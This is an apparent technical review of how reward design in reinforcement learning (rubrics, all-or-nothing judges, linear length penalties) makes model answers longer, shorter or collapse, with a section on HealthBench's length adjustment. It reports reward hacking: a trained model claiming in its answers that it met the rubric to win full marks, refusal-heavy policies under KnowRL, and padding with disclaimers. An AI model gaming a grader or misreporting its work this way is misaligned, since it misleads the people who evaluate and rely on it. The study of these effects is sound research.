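They also report that 36% of the reproduced model's biographies contained true claims that didn't address the prompt, and that the reward rises with the number of such claims. They treat this as reward hacking. The reward does encourage these claims, but 36% was the lowest share among the methods that wrote long answers, and the highest was 46%. The model probably already made such claims before the reinforcement learning began.

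### When one error costs the whole reward

The clearest shortening comes from all-or-nothing rewards, which an answer forfeits by making one mistake. A long answer is much more exposed to this.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used such a reward to train two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. A judge checks every claim in an answer against reference documents and gives 1 point if it finds support for all of them, and otherwise 0. It then deducts up to 0.2 for thin content. An answer that does no more than address the question loses the full 0.2, one with some relevant extra information loses 0.1, and a rich answer loses nothing. (Formatting errors cost another 0.2.)

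That deduction is too small to offset the risk of errors in long answers. Suppose a bare answer is certain to be right and scores 0.8, while a detailed answer scores 1 if it is flawless and 0 otherwise. The detailed answer needs at least an 80% chance of being flawless to match the bare one on average. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a flawless answer falls to about 80% at four claims.

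Both models' answers became much shorter. The table gives the results for the training version Wang and colleagues chose, in which the judge also checks a summary of the model's reasoning. The number of true claims is the number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct.

| Test | Model | Claims per answer | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
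| | Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| Open-ended factual questions (LongFact) | MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

In the biographies, where most claims had been wrong before training, the models mainly dropped errors. Part of the drop in claims came from the trained Qwen3-4B refusing to answer about 30% of these questions. On the other two tests, between 84% and 90% of the claims had been correct before training, and most of the claims the models dropped were true. When answering questions about a document, MiMo-7B dropped 8.8 claims per answer, 7 of them true. Some of these true claims may have been padding, but it's hard to believe that all of them were.

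Wang and colleagues call this an evasive strategy and tried two further remedies. In one, the model earned a point whenever a judge found its answer more informative than the untrained model's, regardless of accuracy. This didn't noticeably increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the trained model's short, accurate ones. The result agrees with the Meta ablation, where a similar comparison made answers more relevant but no more detailed.

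The other remedy rewarded the model for the number of claims in its answer, relative to the untrained model's. Answers did get longer late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. The low accuracy isn't surprising, because rewarding claims without checking them encourages fabrication.

Chen, Asai and colleagues had more success with an all-or-nothing reward that is easier to earn. Their judge compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages and gives 0 only if it finds a contradiction. A true claim that the pages don't mention therefore doesn't lower the reward, whereas Wang and colleagues' judge would have failed the answer. Training reduced the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong. On AlpacaEval, its answers became shorter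 and did about as well, with a length-adjusted win rate of 53.9% compared with 54.7% before training.

This is the best example in these studies of answers becoming shorter for good reason, but it depended on a safeguard outside the reward, GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, the model learnt to collect the reward with very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. The right strength evidently varies, because the main run with the 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without harm. Wang and colleagues had removed the penalty, which may be one reason why their models lost so much true content.

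Refusing to answer is the shortest way to avoid mistakes. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, trains models on short factual questions and gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In four of the five training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the questions, and the average output shrank from 344 tokens to 89.

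GRPO cancels the credit for absence in a rubric formula, but not this point, because only refusals get it. Still, a reward that favours refusals doesn't guarantee that training will produce them. In the fifth run, which used the same scoring of answers and refusals but combined a supervised warm-up with a lower learning rate, refusals stayed near 0.2%.

### Rubrics that made answers longer

Rubrics usually reward content, and this can outweigh the risk of writing more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the more accurate training judge, answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% without it.

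| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The model improved on the criteria that carried the most weight in the rubrics. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a warning or a certain style, made up 90.2% of the weight, and the model's share of these points rose from 27.6% to 42.5% during training. On criteria that require the absence of errors or unwanted content, its share fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, such as a line about consulting a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer.

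Mahmoud and colleagues also followed individual prompts through training. When the answer to a prompt got longer, its score on the presence criteria tended to rise (a correlation of 0.53), while its score on the absence criteria showed no relation to length. They describe this only as a correlation. Learning to cover more of the rubric makes a model's answers longer, but longer answers also cover more of the rubric by chance, and the data can't separate these two effects.

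Answers grew more when the training judge was less accurate. In medicine, they became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini, the less accurate judge, and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. This may be because the weaker judge gives credit for touching on a topic, so an answer that touches on more topics scores higher.

The 78.4% probably overstates how many readers would prefer the original model. The judges without a rubric were instructed to rate conciseness and to rate an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions put a model whose answers have nearly tripled in length at a disadvantage. But the ratings for factual correctness and relevance also fell, and all three judges agreed on the direction.

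These results don't show that negative criteria are harmless, because every weight in these rubrics was positive and criteria that forbid something, such as making up eligibility rules, carried only 5.0% of the weight. A model could therefore gain far more by writing another paragraph than by saying nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest trying targeted negative criteria and a different balance of weights next.

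### Medical rubrics that made answers shorter

Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) also used medical criteria in *Health-SCORE*, but got the opposite result. They condensed HealthBench's physician-written rubrics into 29 reusable criteria, and a language model selects the relevant ones for each prompt, 11.5 on average. The judge gives +1 for each positive criterion the answer meets, −1 for each negative criterion it triggers, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the total divided by the number of selected criteria.

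An answer earns no points under this formula for avoiding a negative criterion. However, a blank answer would satisfy at least five of the positive criteria, because they reward leaving something out, such as not inventing clinical information or not recommending inappropriate antibiotics.

After training, the average answer had 364 tokens, down from 683 for the original model. The model's reasoning before the answer also became shorter, falling from 536 tokens to 422. One reason is the tenth criterion, under which the response "should not be long, redundant, verbose". When this criterion was selected, it was worth about a twelfth of the reward and was also included in the training prompt, so the model had an explicit request for brevity before it began writing.

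That can't be the full explanation, because training on the original rubrics, the physicians' own criteria for each prompt, had much the same effect, shortening answers to 425 tokens. Some of those criteria presumably also penalize wordiness, since Yang and colleagues derived theirs from them. A third reward, based on five general qualities including accuracy and completeness, shortened answers only to 601 tokens.

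The type of task also matters. The training prompts came from the part of HealthBench that deals with health data, where the user often supplies the facts and wants them in a different form. In one example, the user gives a few lines about a child with an ear infection and asks for a standard clinical note. The original Qwen3-32B added unreported examination findings, such as a bulging eardrum, and unrequested treatment advice. The trained model's note contained only what the user had supplied. It scored 0.82, compared with −0.25 for the original model's note. In such a task, the source text limits how much the model can say, and anything it adds is likely to be invented.

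So a good part of this shortening was probably justified. Yang and colleagues report that the training also raised scores on the physicians' rubrics, but they add that short answers don't rule out other ways of exploiting a rubric.

The difference between their results and Mahmoud and colleagues' is in the expected direction, because absence criteria carry more of the weight in HealthBench as a whole than in the rubrics that made answers longer. The original models wrote answers of roughly similar length (2,086 characters is about 500 tokens, at about four characters per token). But the models, judges and tasks also differed, and any of these could have contributed to the difference in results.

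### What decides the direction

During training, a model in effect tries longer and shorter answers and keeps the lengths that score higher. The scoring rules differ in what an additional claim must do to raise the score.

| Reward | When an extra claim raises the expected reward | Change in training |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, no payment for detail (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | Never; at best it changes nothing | 30.0 → 13.6 claims (biographies, Qwen3-8B) |
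| All or nothing, up to 0.2 for detail (Wang and colleagues) | When the detail is worth more than the risk to the whole reward | 23.3 → 15.9 claims (LongFact, MiMo-7B) |
| Criteria for content, faults and brevity (Yang and colleagues) | When it is likelier to meet a criterion than to break one | 683 → 364 tokens |
| Precision alone (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues) | When it is likelier to be true than the current score | 17.5 → 30.0 true claims, from the end of the supervised stage |
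| Rubric with 90% of weight on content (Mahmoud and colleagues) | When it might meet another criterion | 2,086 → 5,778 characters |

Whether answers become shorter seems to depend most on the balance between presence and absence criteria. Answers grew when almost all the points were for content, even though the extra text contained more errors. They shrank when one error could wipe out the reward, even with a bonus of 0.2 for rich content.

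Scoring completeness counteracts this shortening, but only if the points are large enough and the judge checks that the content is correct and relevant. Wang and colleagues' bonus was too small, and their reward per claim led to inaccurate claims. In the Meta study, a larger reward for detail produced true claims that readers hadn't asked for. Leaving completeness out doesn't always shorten answers, since a model with low precision can also improve its average by padding.

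This suggests that a few small penalties among many positive criteria are unlikely to make a model terse, while large penalties are far more likely to if the rubric has few criteria for what the answer should contain. None of these studies varied the share of negative points while keeping the model, prompts and judge the same, so we don't know at what share answers would start to get shorter.

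## What happens when a benchmark subtracts points for length?

Rubrics that award points mostly for content favour long answers in benchmarks such as HealthBench, as well as in training. OpenAI, which developed HealthBench, warned in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria, so they can score higher without being more useful or safer. OpenAI therefore adjusts its reported scores for length on both HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot.

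### The rule

The adjustment is a linear length penalty:

adjusted score = raw score − c × (characters − 2,000)

Only the final answer counts towards the length, not the model's reasoning. The rate c differs between the four versions of the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives it in points per 500 characters, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column below follows from the formula.

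| Benchmark | Points per 500 characters | Credit for a blank answer |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (a difficult subset) | 3.92 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 0.8 |

OpenAI states that shorter answers receive a positive adjustment corresponding to the penalty for longer ones, and its results support this. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764 characters on HealthBench and its score rose from 55.6 to 57.0 after the adjustment, which a penalty on long answers alone could not have produced. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) instead describes a penalty that applies only beyond 2,000 characters.

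A blank answer earns no positive points, so it would score 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, or less if the rubric penalizes omissions.

This assumes that nobody clips the scores of individual answers. The system cards don't discuss clipping, but their numbers are strong evidence for this assumption. If OpenAI raised every negative answer score to zero, a long answer that scored zero before the penalty would lose nothing, and the average would fall by less than the formula predicts. But applying the formula to the average score and average length gives the published result to within 0.1 points for all nine models in the two most recent cards, on all four benchmarks. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also describe a score that is averaged first and clipped afterwards. A 5,000-character answer that earns nothing on HealthBench Professional therefore gets −8.8 points, which lowers the average.

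*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adapts the method but never scores an answer below zero. It also gives zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, so a dangerous answer can't earn points by being brief. But an answer already at zero can get longer without losing more points.

### Where the rate comes from

OpenAI found the rate by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimating a linear relationship between length and score. The rate therefore measures how many points these models gained by writing more. With points subtracted at this rate, the verbosity setting should have little effect, on average, on the scores of similar models.

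That is different from measuring how much an extra paragraph burdens the reader. A more verbose setting presumably adds some useful warnings along with the padding, and the adjustment subtracts points at the same rate for both. The low rate on HealthBench Consensus fits this account, because OpenAI's models score about 95 there and longer answers can raise the score only a little.

The relationship between length and raw score can't stay linear down to very short answers. If a model averages 50 points on HealthBench Professional with 2,000-character answers, extending the line to zero characters predicts a raw score of 44 for an empty answer, which would really score 0 or less. Somewhere below the usual lengths, cutting 500 characters must lower the raw score by far more than 1.47 points. A model therefore can't raise its score by saying almost nothing, because it would lose many more points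 than the credit for brevity adds.

### How the rankings change

OpenAI publishes raw and adjusted scores side by side. The table shows HealthBench results for seven of its models. The last model's results come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Average characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
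| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

After the adjustment for length, GPT-5.1 falls from first place to last, and GPT-6 Astra rises from fifth to first. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the raw scores of OpenAI's models on health questions fell by 7.5 points. The adjusted scores fell by only 0.7 points, so shorter answers could account for nearly all of the raw decline.

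On HealthBench Professional, by contrast, the length adjustment does not change the order of the nine models. The penalty rate is half as high there, and the newest models lead by more. GPT-6 Astra scores highest both before the adjustment (68.2) and after it (64.7). GPT-5.1 is last both times, although the gap between it and the next model grows from 2.0 points to 6.3.

The adjustment matters more for KMed-31B, a medical model built on Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Its developers trained it partly on rubric scores and did not limit the length of its answers. The scores below are for models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, so the scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

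| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 37.92 | 34.17 |

KMed-31B drops from first to third on HealthBench Hard when the benchmark subtracts points for length. Its answers are about 4,100 characters long, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Training had raised its raw score 18.9 points above Gemma's, but the length penalty cuts that lead to 6.8 points. KMed-31B therefore did improve, but by much less than the raw scores suggest.

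Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also swap ranks on HealthBench Professional when points are subtracted for length. The size of Claude's length deduction implies that its answers average about 5,500 characters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model also reports answers that were longer and more detailed than they should be in some conversations about harm reduction.

This second reversal is fragile. OpenAI estimated the rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters from its own models, and Claude may gain a different amount from extra length. At a rate of 1.19, the two models would tie. The reversal on HealthBench Hard is much more robust, because KMed-31B would fall behind GPT-5.6 Sol even at a fifth of the official rate.

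### Writing to the rule

Once a length rule is public, developers can tune their systems' answers to it. Cruz and Rey-Blanco did this openly with MDIA, a medical system that passes each question through several steps, most of them run by Google's Gemini models. They first compared the scores of its answers at different lengths. The right-hand column below applies OpenAI's rate to the midpoint of each length band, or to the whole range for answers under 2,000 characters.

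| Characters | Average rubric score | After adjustment, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 47 | 47–53 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 68 | 67 |
| 4,000–5,000 | 71 | 64 |

The longest band has the best rubric score, but the length adjustment makes 2,000 to 3,000 characters the better target. Answers under 2,000 characters do worst even with the largest possible credit for brevity. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute this to missing clinical details. The bands contain different questions, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions rather than shorter answers.

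They then told the step that writes the answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the final checking step to trim the main text to 3,000. The instructions listed what to cut, such as introductions and filler, and what to keep, including doses, time windows and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7.

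That gain is suspiciously small, because removing 1,594 characters should by itself add 4.7 points under OpenAI's rule. If the reported scores include this adjustment, as the paper's explanation of the gain implies, the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points. The shorter answers probably lost some of the content that the instructions were meant to protect.

The score from a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supports the same conclusion, falling from 67.7 to 65.9. A footnote in the paper describes this as a rise, but the paper's table of versions lists the higher score for the longer answers. The gain with GPT-5.4 is also not large compared with the uncertainty of roughly 2.3 points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco report for a single score.

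A doctor may well prefer an answer that is a third shorter with slightly fewer details, so readers were not necessarily worse off. But the tuning makes comparisons less fair, because MDIA's prompts included a target chosen with the penalty in mind, whereas OpenAI states that the prompts its models receive contain no details of the penalty.

### From a benchmark to a reward

If a developer used the adjusted score as a training reward in GRPO, the 2,000-character reference point would have no effect. It adds the same amount to every answer's score, so it cancels out, as the credit for absence does. The 5.9 points that the blank answer gained from it would cancel too.

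That leaves only the penalty per character. Training on this score would not push a model towards 2,000 characters, because cutting 100 characters earns the same bonus in a 500-character answer as in a 5,000-character one. A cut raises the score only if the bonus is larger than the loss in rubric points.

On the invented rubric with 20 positive points, the 12-sentence answer scored 50 and the 3-sentence answer 45. If every sentence has 100 characters, the long answer still scores higher at the HealthBench Professional rate, by 52.4 to 50.0, but the short one scores higher at the HealthBench Hard rate, by 58.3 to 56.3. One rubric point is worth 5 points on the 100-point scale, which offsets the penalty for about 1,700 extra characters at the Professional rate but only about 640 at the Hard rate.

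The reasoning behind the rate applies less well to training. OpenAI measured how length and score were related in finished models. For a benchmark, it is enough that this relationship roughly holds across the models being compared. Training changes the relationship, so a developer who keeps the rate fixed would be correcting for one that no longer holds. A model that learns to meet more criteria in each paragraph gains more points from a longer answer than the penalty subtracts, so its answers can keep growing. Another model may learn to drop explanations that no criterion rewards.

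The adjusted score can still be useful in training without being part of the reward. KMed-31B's developers used it to compare a reward that adds up separate marks for each criterion with Gunjal and colleagues' implicit method, in which the judge gives one overall rating. Neither reward included a length penalty. These are the results after 200 training steps:

| Reward | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
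|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate marks, added up | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| One overall rating | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

The model trained on separate marks met more of the positive criteria in its training rubrics, 89.6% compared with 72.9%, but its answers were about twice as long. The developers chose the overall rating. They suggest that it stops rising once another detail no longer changes the judge's impression, while a sum of separate marks rises with every additional criterion met.

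The raw scores alone favored the other method, but the adjusted scores count heavily against it. On HealthBench Hard, the deduction implies answers of nearly 8,700 characters, probably far longer than those OpenAI used to set the rate. A blank answer, which would receive a credit of up to 15.7 points, could have outscored a model that met most of its rubric.

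## Why can a linear length penalty make training collapse?

A linear length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token, so adding a sentence raises the reward only if it adds more rubric points than the penalty removes. This trade-off disappears when every answer in a GRPO group gets the same rubric score. The rewards then differ only because of the penalty, and dividing by their standard deviation turns even a tiny penalty into a full-sized training signal toward shorter answers.

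In several experiments, answers first became shorter with little loss of accuracy, and then accuracy fell along with length. A length collapse is a sustained fall in length that also lowers quality. The arithmetic of the penalty partly explains the collapse, but researchers disagree about what triggers it.

### Eight answers with the same score

Suppose a judge gives each of eight answers to the same prompt a full score of 1.0, and the reward subtracts 0.01 for every 100 tokens. The mean reward is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.02.

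| Tokens | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.98 | +1.5 | +0.03 |
| 400 (three answers) | 0.96 | +0.5 | +0.01 |
| 500 (two answers) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 0.93 | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| 900 | 0.91 | −2.0 | −0.04 |

The penalty gives the 200-token answer an advantage of +1.5, which is more than the complete burn answer got for being the best in its group. Without the penalty, all eight advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from this group.

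A smaller penalty doesn't help. Write q for the shared score, k for the penalty per token and ℓ for an answer's length. The reward is q − kℓ, and the standard deviation of the rewards is k times the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is therefore

(mean length − ℓ) / (standard deviation of the lengths)

Both q and k cancel out, so a penalty a hundred times smaller gives the same advantages, apart from the effect of the tiny constant in the divisor. The advantages are also the same when all eight answers score 0, and training then reinforces the shortest of the failed answers.

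The penalty has little effect on the advantage when a group has mixed scores. If four answers score 1 and four score 0, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so two answers with the same score and lengths of 200 and 900 tokens differ by about 0.14 in advantage, compared with 3.5 in the tied group.

If the eight answers are equally good, favouring the shortest is right. But answers with equal scores can differ in ways that the rubric doesn't cover or the judge didn't notice. Negative criteria make this worse, because answers that trigger none of them all get the same marks. On a rubric with only negative criteria, a blank answer ties with the best possible one, and any length penalty then puts the blank answer first.

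The pressure to shorten also doesn't ease as answers shrink. If all eight were a tenth as long, from 20 to 90 tokens, their advantages would be the same. Only lost marks can stop the shortening. A single failure among eight raises the standard deviation to about 0.33, which makes the length differences minor again. But failures can only make answers longer if the longer ones in the group do better, and a model that has stopped writing long answers may produce none to reinforce.

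### How often do scores tie?

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, attempts at an easy problem often tie. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all eight attempts right, and a 44% chance with sixteen.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics and measured how often all sixteen answers to a problem received the same score. An answer that was wrong or too long scored 0. Early in training, all sixteen answers scored 0 on nearly half of the problems. Later, all sixteen scored 1 on nearly 40% of them.

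Ties can be common even with a rubric, which allows many different totals. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found many in *OPD Before RL*, where they trained Qwen2.5 models on science questions using rubrics with only positive criteria. In one run, they trained the model to imitate a stronger model's answers, then used reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. At step 600, all eight answers got full credit on 41.2% of the prompts.

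Many of those answers didn't deserve their scores. The model had learnt to write that it met the rubric instead of doing what the rubric required. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, it described a derivation, stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and got full marks. A keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to ignore these claims, the average score for all answers fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

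The run penalized only overlong answers, so it shows how often scores can tie but not how ties affect length. With a linear penalty, length alone would have set the advantages in the 41.2% of groups with tied scores, and the shortest claim of success would have received the highest advantage. The 41.2% figure comes from one checkpoint of a run that had already gone wrong, so it isn't a typical rate for rubric judges.

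### A comparison of length penalties

The most detailed experiment on collapse uses mathematics problems and no judge. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, with groups of sixteen answers for 1,200 steps. Apart from points for correct formatting, the reward was

reward = c + 0.3 · c · (1 − ℓ/L) − β · (1 − c) · (1 − ℓ/L)

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, and L is the limit of 8,192. The second term gives right answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. The third term makes the reward for wrong answers depend on length too, with a weight of β. The researchers ran the experiment twice with β = 0 and once each with β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

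The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the average number of tokens per answer. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and averaged 5,553 tokens.

| Step | Weight 0, first run | Weight 0, second run | Weight 0.01 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
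| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Four of the five runs collapsed, though all of them would have pleased a developer at step 400. At that step, the model with a penalty weight of 0.01 wrote answers about half as long as before training and had lost one point of accuracy, but by step 800 it had lost 23 points.

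Lee and colleagues say the collapse comes from applying the length term to wrong answers. They argue that in mixed groups, the term pushes steadily towards shorter wrong answers, and that in groups where every answer is wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards becomes tiny and the advantages explode. If the term's weight on wrong answers is 0, all-wrong groups produce no signal and can't cause collapse this way. They attribute the collapse in the second run with a weight of 0 to a less regular version of the same process among right answers.

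The paper also compares other published rewards and reports that training collapsed in all 8 cases with a length signal on wrong answers and in 1 of the 6 cases without one. These counts total 14, but the paper describes only 11 configurations.

### Are wrong answers really the trigger?

The five runs are only weak evidence that the weight affects whether training collapses. If it made no difference and four of the five runs were bound to collapse, there would still be a 40% chance that the survivor was one of the two with a weight of 0. The order of the collapses doesn't strengthen the evidence. The other run with a weight of 0 collapsed at almost the same time as the 0.01 run, and the run with the largest weight was the last to collapse.

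A bigger problem is that the printed formula subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones. With a weight of 0.10, a wrong answer with 1,000 reasoning tokens loses 0.088 and one with 8,000 loses 0.002, so the third term encourages longer wrong answers. But the proof in the appendix assumes that longer wrong answers get lower rewards. Either the code differed from the printed formula, or the three runs with positive weights didn't collapse in the way the proof describes.

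As printed, two of the other rewards don't penalize the length of wrong answers, although the paper counts them as doing so. GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1, whatever its length, and still fell to 55.8%. ReCut divides −1 by the length of a wrong answer, which again favours long ones, and it fell to 65.6%. Only the plain linear penalty, which subtracts 0.3 · ℓ/L from every answer, penalizes longer wrong answers more, as the proof requires. It ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens.

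The proof also overstates the effect on advantages, which stay bounded as lengths converge rather than growing without limit. In the group of two that the proof considers, the advantages are always +1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal. In a group of sixteen, no advantage can exceed about 3.9. However, the advantage's sensitivity to length does grow without limit. One extra token changes the advantage by about 0.005 if lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, and by about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 2 tokens. The model therefore gets full-sized updates over trivial differences, which is harmful but doesn't produce the spikes that the paper describes.

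All-wrong groups are also rare. Lee and colleagues calculate that a model that solves a problem 20% of the time gets all sixteen attempts wrong in only 2.8% of groups, and that a model that solves it 70% of the time almost never does. All-right groups should be much more common for a model that starts at 88.8% on MATH-500, although the training problems may have been harder. In those groups, only the bonus for short right answers determines the advantages.

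Every reward that led to collapse gave a larger bonus for shorter right answers. Training on accuracy alone left the model at 88.8% after 1,000 steps, while its answers shrank to 4,091 tokens. The bonus for right answers therefore seems a more likely cause than the term for wrong ones. The bonus doesn't always cause a collapse, since one run with a weight of 0 did not collapse. ACOER, the paper's method, also avoided collapse using a logarithmic bonus for right answers that it reduces when accuracy drops.

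### Collapse with a penalty on right answers only

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, Dai, Liu and Si (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 0 for every wrong answer and a penalty of up to 0.2 for long right ones. Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps, which is further evidence that the collapse doesn't come from how wrong answers are rewarded.

| | Average accuracy, five tests | GSM8K (school maths) | AIME 2024 (competition maths) |
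|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.9% | 95.4% / 2,370 tokens | 74.1% / 15,326 tokens |
| Length penalty, before the collapse | 81.9% | 95.4% / 1,323 tokens | 71.9% / 9,266 tokens |
| Length penalty, after the collapse | 68.5% | 94.6% / 250 tokens | 32.1% / 2,037 tokens |
| Switching rewards (GRPO-λ) | 83.4% | 95.5% / 1,114 tokens | 74.4% / 8,714 tokens |

After the collapse, the model could still solve school maths problems in a tenth of the tokens, but its accuracy on competition problems had more than halved. This suggests that the model learnt to keep its output short in general, rather than to adjust the amount of reasoning to each problem. If so, training on easy problems with tied scores can make the model worse at hard ones.

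Ties alone can't explain why this run collapsed so early. The researchers chose training problems that the model solved in two to six of eight attempts, so few groups would have had sixteen right answers at first. But the penalty itself also amplifies small differences in length. It measures how many standard deviations an answer's length is above or below the average for right answers, then applies an S-shaped curve. A right answer one standard deviation below the average scores 0.09 more than one the same distance above it, whether a standard deviation is 1,000 tokens or 10. The pressure to shorten answers therefore doesn't fade as their lengths converge, as in the tied group of eight.

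Dai and colleagues' remedy, GRPO-λ, ranks the groups in each batch by their share of correct answers. The top 20% of groups get the length penalty, and answers in the rest score 1 if correct and 0 if not. Accuracy was still stable at step 100.

The method applies the penalty where ties are most likely, so amplification still occurs, but only in a fifth of the groups. In the rest, the reward depends only on correctness. The researchers also report that accuracy was hard to maintain when the penalized share was too large, and that reasoning shrank rapidly when the training problems were too easy. Both observations are consistent with the effect of ties, since easy problems produce more groups in which only length varies.

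### Do hard problems suffer most?

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Think Dense, Not Long*, in which a linear penalty harms training when few answers in a group are right. Suppose two of eight answers are right, one with 2,000 tokens and the other with 6,000. Each right answer scores 1, minus 0.01 per 100 tokens, and each wrong answer scores 0. The rewards are 0.8, 0.4 and six zeros.

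Before the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a right answer is

(1 − share right) − penalty per token × (its length − share right × average length of right answers)

The right answers average 4,000 tokens, but the formula multiplies this by the share of answers that are right, 25%, which gives a baseline of only 1,000 tokens for the long answer. Peng and colleagues call this a diluted baseline. After the division, the long answer has an advantage of +0.90, compared with +1.73 without the penalty. If the problem usually takes 6,000 tokens to solve, training reinforces the useful solution about half as strongly as it would without the penalty.

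With a linear length penalty, training still reinforces long solutions to hard problems, but less strongly. On easy problems, it can discourage long answers even when they are correct. For example, if all eight answers in a group are right and average 4,000 tokens, a 6,000-token answer gets a negative advantage.

Their results also show that the linear penalty can reduce accuracy on easy problems. It cut a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers on GSM8K from 1,683 tokens to 421, and accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. On the much harder AIME 2025, length fell only from 12,158 tokens to 10,160, and accuracy rose from 21.9% to 23.3%, though a model trained without a penalty reached 25.0%. Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed penalty is too weak on easy problems and too strong on hard ones, but for this model it was already too strong on the easy ones.

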